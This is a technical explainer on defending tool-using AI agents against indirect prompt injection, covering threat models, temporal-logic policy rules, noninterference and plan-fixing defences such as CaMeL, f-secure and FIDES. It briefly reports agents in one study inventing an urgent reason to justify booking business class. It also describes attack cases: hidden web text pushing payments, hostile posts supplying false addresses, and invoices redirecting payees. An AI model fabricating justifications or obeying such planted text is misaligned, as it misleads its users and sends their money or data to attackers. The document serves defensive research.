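# Keeping a tool-using AI agent's plan intact: specifying, testing and auditing its tool-call sequences

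## Agents, plans and the inputs an attacker can control

A tool-using agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The user asks for something in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, such as a function that searches a mailbox or makes a payment, the program runs it, and the model reads the result and picks again until the job is finished. An agent that works through a mailbox or a web page reads text that strangers wrote, and an attacker can place instructions in that text to make the agent depart from the user's task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes into the prompt itself.

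Attackers already try this outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, but even a 0.5% success rate is worrying when an attacker can easily try many times.

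### The loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Code in the application runs the operation, then sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the user's request, the call and its result. The model either issues another call or writes its answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack an agent, lists three conditions that end the cycle: the agent reaches the goal, the budget runs out, or the model refuses.

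A separate program can improve security by blocking a tool call after the model requests it but before it runs. The application's owner cannot always intervene at that point, though. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and usually reports a call to the application only after it has run.

A plan is the set of tools an agent intends to call, their order, and which result feeds which call. The planner is whatever produces the plan, usually the model. In the common design, the planner never writes out the full plan. *ACE*, a security design that Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS conference in 2026, describes planning and execution in such agents as interleaved. In its example, a user asks the agent to email a file to someone. The model decides to read the file, the application reads it, and the model decides to send the email only after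 it has received the contents. Interleaving lets the model try something else if a search finds nothing or a call fails, which a fixed list of steps may not allow.

The price is easiest to see in notation. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) treats the next call as the output of a function, which without an attack would read:

$$C_{t+1} = M(T_u, (C_1, O_1), \ldots, (C_t, O_t))$$

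Here $M$ is the model, $T_u$ the user's task, each $C$ a tool call and each $O$ its result. The model chooses each call based on every earlier result, so an attacker who can alter one result may well change the next call. Nothing in the formula marks $O_t$ as carrying less authority than $T_u$. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "principal trust inversion" for the way tool results flow back into planning as if they were authoritative, although they come from the least trusted party. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that retrieved content can persist through later steps, so a hostile web page that the agent reads early can affect the tenth call as well as the second.

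Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each third-party app in its own sandbox. In their test, a user asked for the fare between two streets and had two fare-calculating apps installed, one of which the attacker controlled. The attacker's app returned output that reached the planner, the model that picks the next step. The system then reported a technical fault and stopped without calling the other app, which worked. Sandboxing the apps did not prevent this, because the planner still read the output of the attacker's app.

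### A three-step plan and a hostile post

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a plan small enough to keep in mind, which they use to demonstrate a checker that inspects plans before they run:

1. Read the messages in the channel "general".
2. Extract Bob's email address from those messages.
3. Send a direct message to that address, saying "Meeting at 3pm".

The second step calls a language model that has no tools and can only read the messages and return an address. This arrangement comes from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence that CaMeLoT extends. Step 2 uses the result of step 1, and the address it returns becomes the recipient in step 3. Anyone who can post in the channel can therefore influence the message to Bob.

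Suppose one of the posts is hostile and an ordinary looping agent is doing the job. The model reads the post before choosing its next call, so the post may lead it to make a call that the user's request gave no reason for, such as sending the channel's contents to an outsider, or to stop before it writes to Bob. The attacker has then changed the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order.

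The post could instead supply a false address for Bob. The agent would then read the channel, extract the address and send its message as planned, but to the wrong person. This attack changes the data flow, meaning which values reach which arguments. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that such an attack needs no malicious instruction. In their example, an invoice carries the attacker's bank account, so the payment goes to the attacker even though every step is the one the user wanted. A filter that searches content for hidden commands may miss the false address because it is not a command, and a check on the order of the calls would find the order correct.

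An instruction can corrupt data flow too. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a user who asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file gets the agent to include secret settings in the report. The agent makes the email call the user asked for, but with the wrong contents. The classification depends on what the attack changed, not on how the attacker changed it.

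Qu and colleagues add a further kind of harm that is neither of these, which they call judgment manipulation. An agent that reviews scientific papers may give a better score to a paper that praises itself. It has called the right tools on the right document, and the review is still wrong. Their requirement is that

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

where $J$ is the agent's decision, $q$ the user's query, $d$ the material the agent must read, and $\delta$ any added text that has no bearing on the correct answer. This is easier to write than to test, because somebody has to say which text has no bearing. It also marks a limit on what rules about tool calls can achieve. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection of control flow and data flow, and with no protection of judgment. The messaging plan gives this attack little to work with, as finding an address takes almost no weighing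 up. An agent that ranks products for a shopper is far more exposed.

### Who can write what

An attacker may also be able to use inputs other than the channel's posts. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) models the planner as choosing each action based on the agent's memory and the descriptions of all the tools it can see. Operators also give most agents standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. Different people can write each of these inputs. Researchers use a threat model, a list of what the attacker can and cannot do, to state which inputs they assume are safe.

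| Input | Who can write it | How published threat models treat it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user | Nikolaou and colleagues, Girrens and Wang and Li and colleagues all trust it |
| Operator's instructions and settings | Whoever deploys the agent | Nikolaou and colleagues trust the system prompt; Girrens and Wang trust the deployer's policies and settings |
| Tool names and descriptions | The tool's developer | Li and colleagues define a weak threat model that trusts descriptions and a strong one that does not; Girrens and Wang let the attacker write them |
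| Tool results | The tool's developer, and anyone who can write to the source it reads | Nikolaou and colleagues trust the results of some tools; Girrens and Wang let the attacker put arbitrary values in them |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier | Girrens and Wang give a stored result the same restrictions as a fresh one |

Trust in the user's request is the closest thing to a shared assumption among threat models, and it is partly a convenience. Someone has to define the task, and a defence that did not trust the user would have no task to protect. But when a user pastes a stranger's document into the request, the request contains untrusted text, and a threat model that trusts the whole request does not cover that case.

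Disagreement starts with the tools, which many agents get through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models in applications to outside services, called servers, that offer data and tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. The server supplies each tool's name, description and schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes). The standard states that applications should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but that the protocol cannot enforce this.

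OpenAI explains that its software inserts function definitions into the system message, which also carries the operator's instructions. A tool description written by a third party can therefore end up in the part of the conversation that most threat models treat as safe. Li and colleagues showed that a hostile description can change which tool the planner picks. Yet according to Qu and colleagues, most published defences assume that the tools are trustworthy.

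Tool results are hard to label as simply trusted or untrusted. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides the tools that fetch information into trusted ones, which the agent's own provider fully controls, and untrusted ones, whose data outsiders can influence. This works well enough for a company's price list, which is trusted, and a mailbox, which is untrusted. A calendar is harder to classify because, as Nikolaou and colleagues observe, either the user or someone else may have written an event's description, and the planner generally cannot determine which before it makes the call. Their checker treats a value as untrusted whenever it cannot determine the source in advance, a cautious rule that blocks some harmless plans. Error messages also belong in this row of the table. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry,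 which gives the tool's developer another way to add text to the planner's input.

Memory has all of these problems, and attacks through it can also be delayed. It includes the current conversation as well as notes and documents that the agent keeps between sessions. A hostile invoice that the agent saves on Monday may cause harm on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the bill.

### Planning integrity, execution integrity and ordinary mistakes

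Two properties follow from the split between control flow and data flow. An agent has planning integrity if untrusted input cannot change the plan it makes for the user's request. It has execution integrity if the calls it makes, and the values in them, stay within what the plan and the operator's rules allow. A post that makes the agent skip Bob breaks planning integrity. A false address breaks execution integrity only if the rules restrict where a recipient's address may come from. Without that restriction, the message still goes to the attacker even though the agent has broken no rule.

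Researchers draw the boundary between planning integrity and execution integrity in slightly different places. Girrens and Wang match planning integrity to control flow and execution integrity to data flow. Li and colleagues also say that an attacker breaches execution integrity by changing the course of a run already under way. The boundary can hardly be drawn for a looping agent because it plans while it executes, so a post that changes the third call changes both the plan and the run. The two properties are clearly separate only when the agent commits to a whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. The plan can then remain unchanged even though the address is false.

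Neither property ensures that a plan does what the user asked. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, with no hostile text and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the planner. In 22 of the tasks, the plan passed the security checks of both CaMeL and CaMeLoT but failed to do what the user had asked. They expect a stronger planner to do better, which seems likely. Work on integrity mostly leaves out ordinary mistakes like these, and Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude failures unrelated to information flow.

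An attack and a model error have different causes, but the agent's trace may not show which one occurred. A trace is the ordered list of the calls an agent made, with their arguments and results. A message to the wrong address looks much the same in the trace whether an attacker planted the address or the model confused two people named Bob. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs provenance, a record of where each value came from, and needs to know who could have written to that source.

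Securing an agent, or judging whether others have secured it, therefore starts with machine-checkable rules for which tools may run, in what order, and with data from where. The next job is to protect the plan, ideally by fixing it before the agent reads anything hostile, and to choose tools without relying on their descriptions. A checker can then compare the plan with the rules before the run, and a monitor can compare each call with them during it. Somebody also has to decide what happens when a legitimate result gives the agent a good reason to change the plan. The defence then needs testing against attackers who adapt to it. The last jobs are to keep a tamper-evident record of the calls and to audit it against the plan. The agent's own summary cannot replace that record, because the model that writes the summary may also have read the hostile post.

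## Writing the rules for tool choice, call order and data dependencies

A rule is a statement about an agent's tool calls that a program can check against a trace, and a set of rules is a policy. "Never delete a message" is a rule, but "Be careful with customer data" is not, because no program can tell from a trace whether the agent was careful. Most rules specify which tools the agent may use, which calls must come before or after others, where an argument's value may come from, or what the agent must do before it stops.

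The table gives an example of each. The refund rules follow examples in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026). The rule about the email's body comes from *Agenra*, a policy language for agents (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026).

| Matter | Plain-language rule | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Never delete a message | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{delete}$ |
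| Call order | No refund before a policy check | $\neg\mathit{refund}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{check}$ |
| Origin of a value | The email's body must come from the tool that removes private fields | `origin report_body {via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize}` |
| Duty before stopping | Send a confirmation after every refund | $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{confirm})$ |

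Only the rule on deletion can be checked by looking at a single call. Xiao and colleagues constructed traces in which every call was acceptable by itself but the sequence broke a rule, for example by making a third transfer where the policy allows two. Rules like these have to be written in a notation that can express time.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

The bold letters in the table belong to linear temporal logic, or LTL, which extends ordinary true-or-false logic to sequences of events. For an agent, an event is a tool call together with its result, and each event makes some propositions true, such as "this call issues a refund". Four operators do most of the work:

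- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always") means that $p$ holds at this event and at every later one.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") means that $p$ holds at this event or at some later one.
- $p\ \mathbf{U}\ q$ ("until") means that $q$ holds now or later, and that $p$ holds at every event before then.
- $p\ \mathbf{W}\ q$ ("weak until") means the same, except that $q$ may never happen, in which case $p$ must hold to the end.

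"Until" is the only one that needs its own definition. For a trace $\sigma$ of $n$ events, numbered from 0, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) give the standard one in *MENTOR*:

$$\sigma, i \models p\,\mathbf{U}\,q \iff \text{for some } j \text{ with } i \le j < n:\ \sigma, j \models q \text{ and } \sigma, k \models p \text{ whenever } i \le k < j$$

The left side means that $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ is true at event $i$. The other operators follow from $\mathbf{U}$: $\mathbf{F}\,q$ is $\mathit{true}\ \mathbf{U}\ q$, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ is $\neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg p$, and $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$ is $(p\,\mathbf{U}\,q) \lor \mathbf{G}\,p$.

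If the refund rule used the until operator $\mathbf{U}$ instead of $\mathbf{W}$, the agent would have to make a policy check in every session, even one in which a customer only asks about opening hours. With $\mathbf{W}$, the agent has to make the check only before issuing a refund.

LTL originally described infinite sequences, which suit a server that is meant to run forever. Agent sessions end, so researchers use a version for finite traces. In this version, an agent that must "eventually" send the confirmation has failed if the trace ends without it, while an infinite trace would always leave more time to send it.

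### The travel-booking manual

The MENTOR system turns a written procedure manual into rules and enforces them while an agent works. Its running example is a short manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

Write $x$ for the origin and $y$ for the destination. With the propositions' names shortened, the rule about checking first is

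$$\neg(\mathit{train}_{xy} \lor \mathit{flight}_{xy})\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{check}_{xy}$$

where $\mathit{train}$ and $\mathit{flight}$ are calls that try to book and $\mathit{check}$ is a call to the distance tool. The rule about short trips is

$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{short}_{xy} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{flight}_{xy})$$

where $\mathit{short}$ holds when the distance tool returns less than 500 km. The inner "always" makes the ban last for the rest of the session. An agent could obey both rules by checking the distance and then stopping, so the policy also needs a duty:

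$$\mathbf{F}(\mathit{trainOK}_{xy} \lor \mathit{flightOK}_{xy})$$

The "OK" propositions hold only if the booking tool confirms success. A failed attempt to book does not discharge the duty.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. An agent that tries to book immediately breaks the rule that it must check the distance first. If it does check, the tool returns 700 km, so the ban on short flights does not apply. Booking business class is still wrong because the user gave no urgent reason. Booking economy breaks no rule, and the agent has fulfilled its duty once the tool confirms the booking.

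The rule on business class concerns an argument's value, which may be any text or number, while LTL handles only propositions that are true or false. Anand and colleagues therefore write it as a separate constraint: if the class is "business", the session history must establish both the urgent reason and the lack of economy seats. Checking the history is important because, without MENTOR, the agents they tested often made up an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. A rule that only required a non-empty reason field would have allowed this. The reason must come from the user, so this is partly a rule about where a value comes from.

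The formula for checking first also has a gap. As printed, $\mathit{check}$ is true of any call to the distance tool, including one that returns an error. A failed check therefore satisfies this formula but leaves the ban on short flights with no distance to apply to, so the agent could book a 300 km flight without breaking either formula. An easy fix is to require the check to have returned a distance.

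### Why each rule needs its own route

The subscripts are easy to leave out, but all three rules need them. Without them, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, whose distance the agent never looked up. One short result would ban flights on every route for the rest of the session, and a confirmed booking to any destination would fulfil the duty.

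MENTOR keeps a separate copy of each rule for each route and uses a call's arguments to determine which copy applies. For this to work, the rule's author must write a parameter beside the proposition and also state the test that compares the call's origin and destination with $x$ and $y$. The software ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces when it compares names, but it would presumably treat an airport code and a city's name as different places unless the rule's author provides for them.

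The refund rule in the table has the same weakness. One policy check permits every later refund in the session, for any customer. A reader can't tell from the formula whether the company intended this.

### Breaches at a step and duties at the end

An agent breaks the ban on short flights at a particular call, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the breach. A monitor that sees the call before it runs can block it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. The duty to obtain a confirmed booking is different because the agent might still fulfil it until the run ends.

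Xiao and colleagues handle the difference by giving a formula one of four verdicts partway through a session: permanently satisfied, permanently broken, satisfied so far, or unsatisfied so far. Right after a refund, the duty to send a confirmation is unsatisfied so far. If the session ends in that state, the verdict becomes a failure. They prove that, for safety properties, checks during the run find the same breaches as checks on the finished trace, provided the rule's assumptions about the agent's environment hold. Open-ended duties need an extra check at the end of the session.

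An author can sometimes turn a duty into something a monitor can enforce earlier. One way is to set a deadline, for example by requiring the confirmation to be the very next call. Another is to treat stopping as a call, named "done", and forbid it until the booking is confirmed:

$$\neg\mathit{done}\ \mathbf{W}\ (\mathit{trainOK}_{xy} \lor \mathit{flightOK}_{xy})$$

However, an agent that runs out of budget never calls "done", so it satisfies the rewritten rule without booking anything. It is safer to keep the original duty as well and check it when the session closes. Duties also need explicit exceptions. If the manual lets the agent give up when no seats remain, the formula must include that alternative, or a legitimate failure will be flagged as a breach.

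### Where a value may come from

Catching the false address for Bob in the messaging plan takes a rule about the address's origin. Shivakumar and colleagues work through a similar task, in which an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. They need several rules for this one sentence:

- The body must be a result of Sanitize, the tool that selects the public fields.
- The recipient must be the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
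- The agent may attempt to send only once, and a failed attempt counts.
- Only data with the label "Public" may reach the mail tool.

The rule about Sanitize is needed as well as the label because unrelated text can also be public. Without the rule, the agent could send Alice something that had nothing to do with the report. The software therefore records which call produced each value, and it rejects a body from any other tool, even if the text is identical to Sanitize's output.

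Shivakumar and colleagues point out that this rule is still incomplete. It specifies only the last tool to handle the body, so the output qualifies even if the agent runs Sanitize on text that an attacker wrote. Requiring Sanitize's input to come from the tool that reads the report prevents this while allowing all six legitimate orders of carrying out the task.

For the messaging plan, a rule requiring recipients to come from a directory would block the false address. It would also block the plan as written, which takes Bob's address from the channel, so the operator would have to supply a directory or accept the risk of a false address. If an attacker can edit the directory, the agent can follow the rule and still write to the wrong person.

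### Noninterference

Rules like these close off particular harms, each of which somebody has to foresee. Noninterference is a more general requirement: untrusted input should make no difference to the choices that matter. Let $t$ be the trusted input, such as the user's request, and $u$ the untrusted input. Let $P(t,u)$ be the agent's protected choices in the resulting run. Then

$$P(t, u) = P(t, u') \quad \text{for all } t, u \text{ and } u'$$

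Noninterference requires that two runs that differ only in what outsiders wrote make the same protected choices. Unlike an LTL formula, which is evaluated on one trace, noninterference compares two, so nobody can establish it by watching a single run. A language model may also choose differently when it receives the same input twice, so the requirement then applies to the probabilities of the choices rather than to the choices in any one run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a noninterference theorem for every agent written in the paper's small programming language. The theorem disregards differences in whether a run finishes.

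How strict noninterference is depends on what the rule writer chooses to protect. If $P$ contains only the names and order of the tools in the plan, noninterference amounts to planning integrity. If $P$ also contains every argument, few useful agents can satisfy noninterference. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice. The invoice is untrusted, since anyone could have sent it, but the agent is supposed to pay the amount it states. Two invoices with different amounts lead to different payments, so an agent that does its job violates strict noninterference.

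A common remedy is to let the program declare an untrusted value acceptable for a particular use, which researchers call endorsement. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find every exception. Dongol objects that a model chooses an agent's behaviour afresh for each task, so somebody would have to write endorsements for each task too. This seems a fair worry for a general assistant, but it has less force for a company that runs the same few workflows every day. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) instead builds the exception into the definition by listing what the agent may learn from untrusted input.

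### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues start from what the user wanted. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, and ask that the result preserve the intent. Their proposal, intent-to-execution integrity, requires four properties to hold together:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
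- Data flow integrity: the values in tool calls respect restrictions on where data may come from and go.
- Judgment integrity: the agent resists the judgment manipulation described earlier.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its documentation describes. An image generator that secretly reads the user's login keys fails this test.

The proposal relaxes noninterference in two places. Judgment integrity lets the agent's decision depend on what it reads, as long as that content is relevant. Instruction integrity lets a user delegate. For example, asking the agent to follow a recipe authorises the recipe's steps, within the scope of that delegation.

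Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are enough because an agent only ever reasons, constructs a call or executes one, and each way of corrupting those steps violates one of the properties. The difficulty then lies in defining the properties. Suppose the last step of a recipe is to email the recipe to ten friends. Whether this falls within the delegated scope depends on what the user had in mind, which no formula in the proposal captures. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an earlier proposal, has the same problem because an identical action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and why. It assumes functions that can supply this information and leaves building them to future work. Both proposals are best read as targets for a policy, not as replacements for one.

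Dongol offers a requirement that needs less knowledge of the user's mind. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan, using an imaginary model that reads untrusted content as data and never obeys it. Let $TE(\tau)$ be the list of trusted inputs and effects in a run $\tau$, in the order they occurred. The agent has relative integrity if, whenever two of its runs have the same trusted inputs but different lists, the reference could have produced each list:

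$$TE(\hat\tau) = TE(\tau) \quad \text{for some run } \hat\tau \text{ of the reference}$$

The reference may read a different invoice to arrive at the same actions. Relative integrity therefore holds even when an invoice contains the instruction "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent obeys, because an ordinary invoice that named Mallory as payee would have produced the same payment. It fails if the invoice causes the agent to make an additional payment or to delete an email afterwards, because no invoice makes the reference do either.

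The verdict locates the fault in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names. Making the model better at ignoring instructions would not have stopped the payment to Mallory, so the company needs a rule that restricts payees. The list's order also matters, because if an attacker delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it, the effects are the same as in a normal run and only the order reveals the attack.

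### Translating a written policy

Most organisations write their policies in prose, and somebody must turn them into rules. Language models now do much of this work. In MENTOR, a translator model reads the manual and the tool list and writes the formulas. An evaluator model reads the manual and writes test traces, which it labels as compliant or not. A conventional program, the conflict checker, runs the formulas on the traces and reports each disagreement with the labels. The translator then revises its formulas or contests the label by citing the manual. A third model coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disputes. The loop stops when the formulas and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

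Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only some evidence that the formulas are right. If every test trace involves a single trip, formulas with no subscripts would pass every test and fail only when a user booked two trips in one session. Formulas that mishandle a failed distance check would also pass if the evaluator never thought to include one. The translator and evaluator also read the same manual and may misread a sentence in the same way.

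In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study formal descriptions of what short programs should do. They asked a model for 30 descriptions of one task. Five were correct, but eight shared a single mistake, so a vote would have chosen a wrong description. They call a description sound if it allows only behaviour the user intends, and complete if it allows all of it. By these definitions, a missing rule makes an agent's policy unsound, and an overly strict rule makes it incomplete. No program can check either property, because only the user knows what they intend.

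Their partial remedy is to have the model write the description in two formal languages with deliberately different structures, and to accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This raised the share of accepted descriptions that were correct by 12.0% on one programming benchmark and 42.9% on another, compared with the best alternative they tried. Nobody seems to have tried this method on agent policies yet.

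Automatic checks are much better at catching malformed rules than wrong ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but found no study of open-ended tasks in which they got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses the logic language Datalog, proposes checking that at least one formal rule covers each written requirement. This would catch a missing rule but not an incorrect one.

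A policy can also appear thorough because it blocks too much. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule medical-records policy, 23 rules of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. Their rules blocked 253 of the 259 recorded runs in which the agent tried to write to a record during an ordinary task. They measured how much of the policy the rules enforced but not whether agents could still do their work, so the result doesn't show whether the translation is faithful or simply forbids nearly all writing. Their rule language, Cedar, also has no memory of earlier calls, and they left rules about call order to future work.

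Human review helps, though it too can miss things. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to read. Yet one of their own examples pairs the rule "after reading untrusted content, ask for confirmation again before sending" with a formula equivalent to

$$\neg\mathit{send}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{confirm}$$

This formula never mentions reading. An agent that gets confirmation, then reads a hostile page, then sends a message would satisfy it. A formula closer to the words is

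$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{read} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{send}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{confirm}))$$

A checker can miss more unsafe traces because rules are missing than because it misreads the trace. Xiao and colleagues checked 5,435 recorded unsafe traces from a benchmark of customer-service procedures against rules that people had inspected beforehand, and caught 75.1% of them. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised the figure only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to requirements that their rules did not cover.

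## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

An agent can commit to a plan before its planner reads anything except the user's request. Untrusted text that the agent reads later then can't change which tools it calls. In the plan to message Bob, a hostile post could no longer add a fourth step, but it could still supply a false address. Most of these designs therefore also label each value with where it came from and check the labels before a call runs.

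### One model to plan, another to read

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) illustrates the pattern with a request to find some meeting notes and send an employee a summary. A privileged model reads the request and chooses the tools without ever seeing the notes. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot reach the model that chooses the tool calls.

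*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) added a security proof for its system, f-secure. The planner writes one step at a time, and each step refers to earlier results by number instead of containing them. A monitor checks that a result is labeled as trusted before the planner may read it. In one test, the user asked the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeded 1,000 dollars. The search returned two emails from colleagues, whom the user trusted, and one from an attacker. The monitor withheld only the attacker's email, so the planner could still see that one budget was 1,024 dollars.

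Wu and colleagues prove noninterference for the choice of steps. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are two versions of what the agent might read that differ only in their untrusted parts, then for every request $q$ and sequence of steps $\pi$

$$\Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2]$$

A step refers to Bob's address instead of containing it, so the equation holds even if the message goes to an attacker. Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure does not check whether each argument is trustworthy. The proof also assumes honest tools and correct labels. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that only make something fail, which may matter because the planner writes a new step whenever one fails, so an attacker who can cause a failure might influence the plan.

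f-secure stopped every attack in InjectAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, with four models of the time. Without it, the benchmark's basic attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo and 51.6% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The zero is close to automatic, though. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result in this test as untrusted, so the planner had nothing hostile to read. They measured performance on ordinary tasks separately, using other benchmarks.

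### How CaMeL runs a plan

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released CaMeL in 2025 and published it at the SaTML conference in 2026. Its privileged model writes the entire plan at once, as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the message to Bob, the program would look roughly like this:

```
posts = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", posts)
send_direct_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
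```

Nikolaou and colleagues describe the parts of the system, which would handle this program as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program.
2. An interpreter, a conventional program that executes the code line by line, reads the channel. It stores the posts with two labels, one for their sources and one for the people who may read them.
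3. The interpreter gives the posts to the quarantined model and stores the address that comes back, again with labels.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs the rule for the messaging tool. The rule is a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Only the rule in step 4 can stop a false address, but a rule strict enough to do so also blocks Bob's real address when it comes from the channel.

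CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any tool results, so it needs to know their format in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description in the two benchmarks they used, as CaMeL's developers had done. This only has to be done once for each set of tools, but an operator who skips it will get plans that fail for reasons unrelated to security.

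### How labels combine

Most values in a run come from several others, so the software needs a way to combine labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual method. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read a value $x$, and $W(x)$ the set of people who could have written to it. If $z$ is made from $x$ and $y$, then

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y) \qquad W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y)$$

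Suppose Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Ben and Carol may read a report that draws on both. If the same groups could edit the documents, all four people could have influenced the report. Many systems simplify the list of people who could have influenced data to a label of "trusted" or "untrusted", and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

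Language models need a cautious version of this method because nobody can reliably tell which sentence of a prompt led to an answer. The answer normally takes the combined label of everything in the prompt, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, even if the quarantined model wrote every word of it.

### What a fixed plan stops on its own

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its rules switched on and off. They also found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the attacker needs a call that no sensible plan for the task would contain, such as a payment when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. A fixed plan should defeat these attacks without any rules. In the other 47, the plan may already include the call the attacker wants.

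| Model | Rules | Task attempts completed, no attack | Successful attacks, among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The 48 attempts are three tries at each of only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are wide. Still, fixing the plan stopped nearly all the attacks. Adding the rules stopped the last five but also nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

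Two of those five attacks belonged to the group that a fixed plan should defeat. Planning integrity offers little protection when the plan is to do whatever a file says. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the privileged model wrote a program that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction required. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the calls without changing the program.

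Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other agents, while Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the performance loss from CaMeL and similar defences at up to 30%. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Costa and colleagues found that in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5.0% of its office tasks, the right calls depend on what a tool returns. The banking results above therefore probably overstate the performance loss for an office assistant.

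### FIDES: planning between calls

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the ordinary loop in which the planner chooses one call at a time. The planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, carries a combined label. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted, and the rules forbid calls that require a trusted context.

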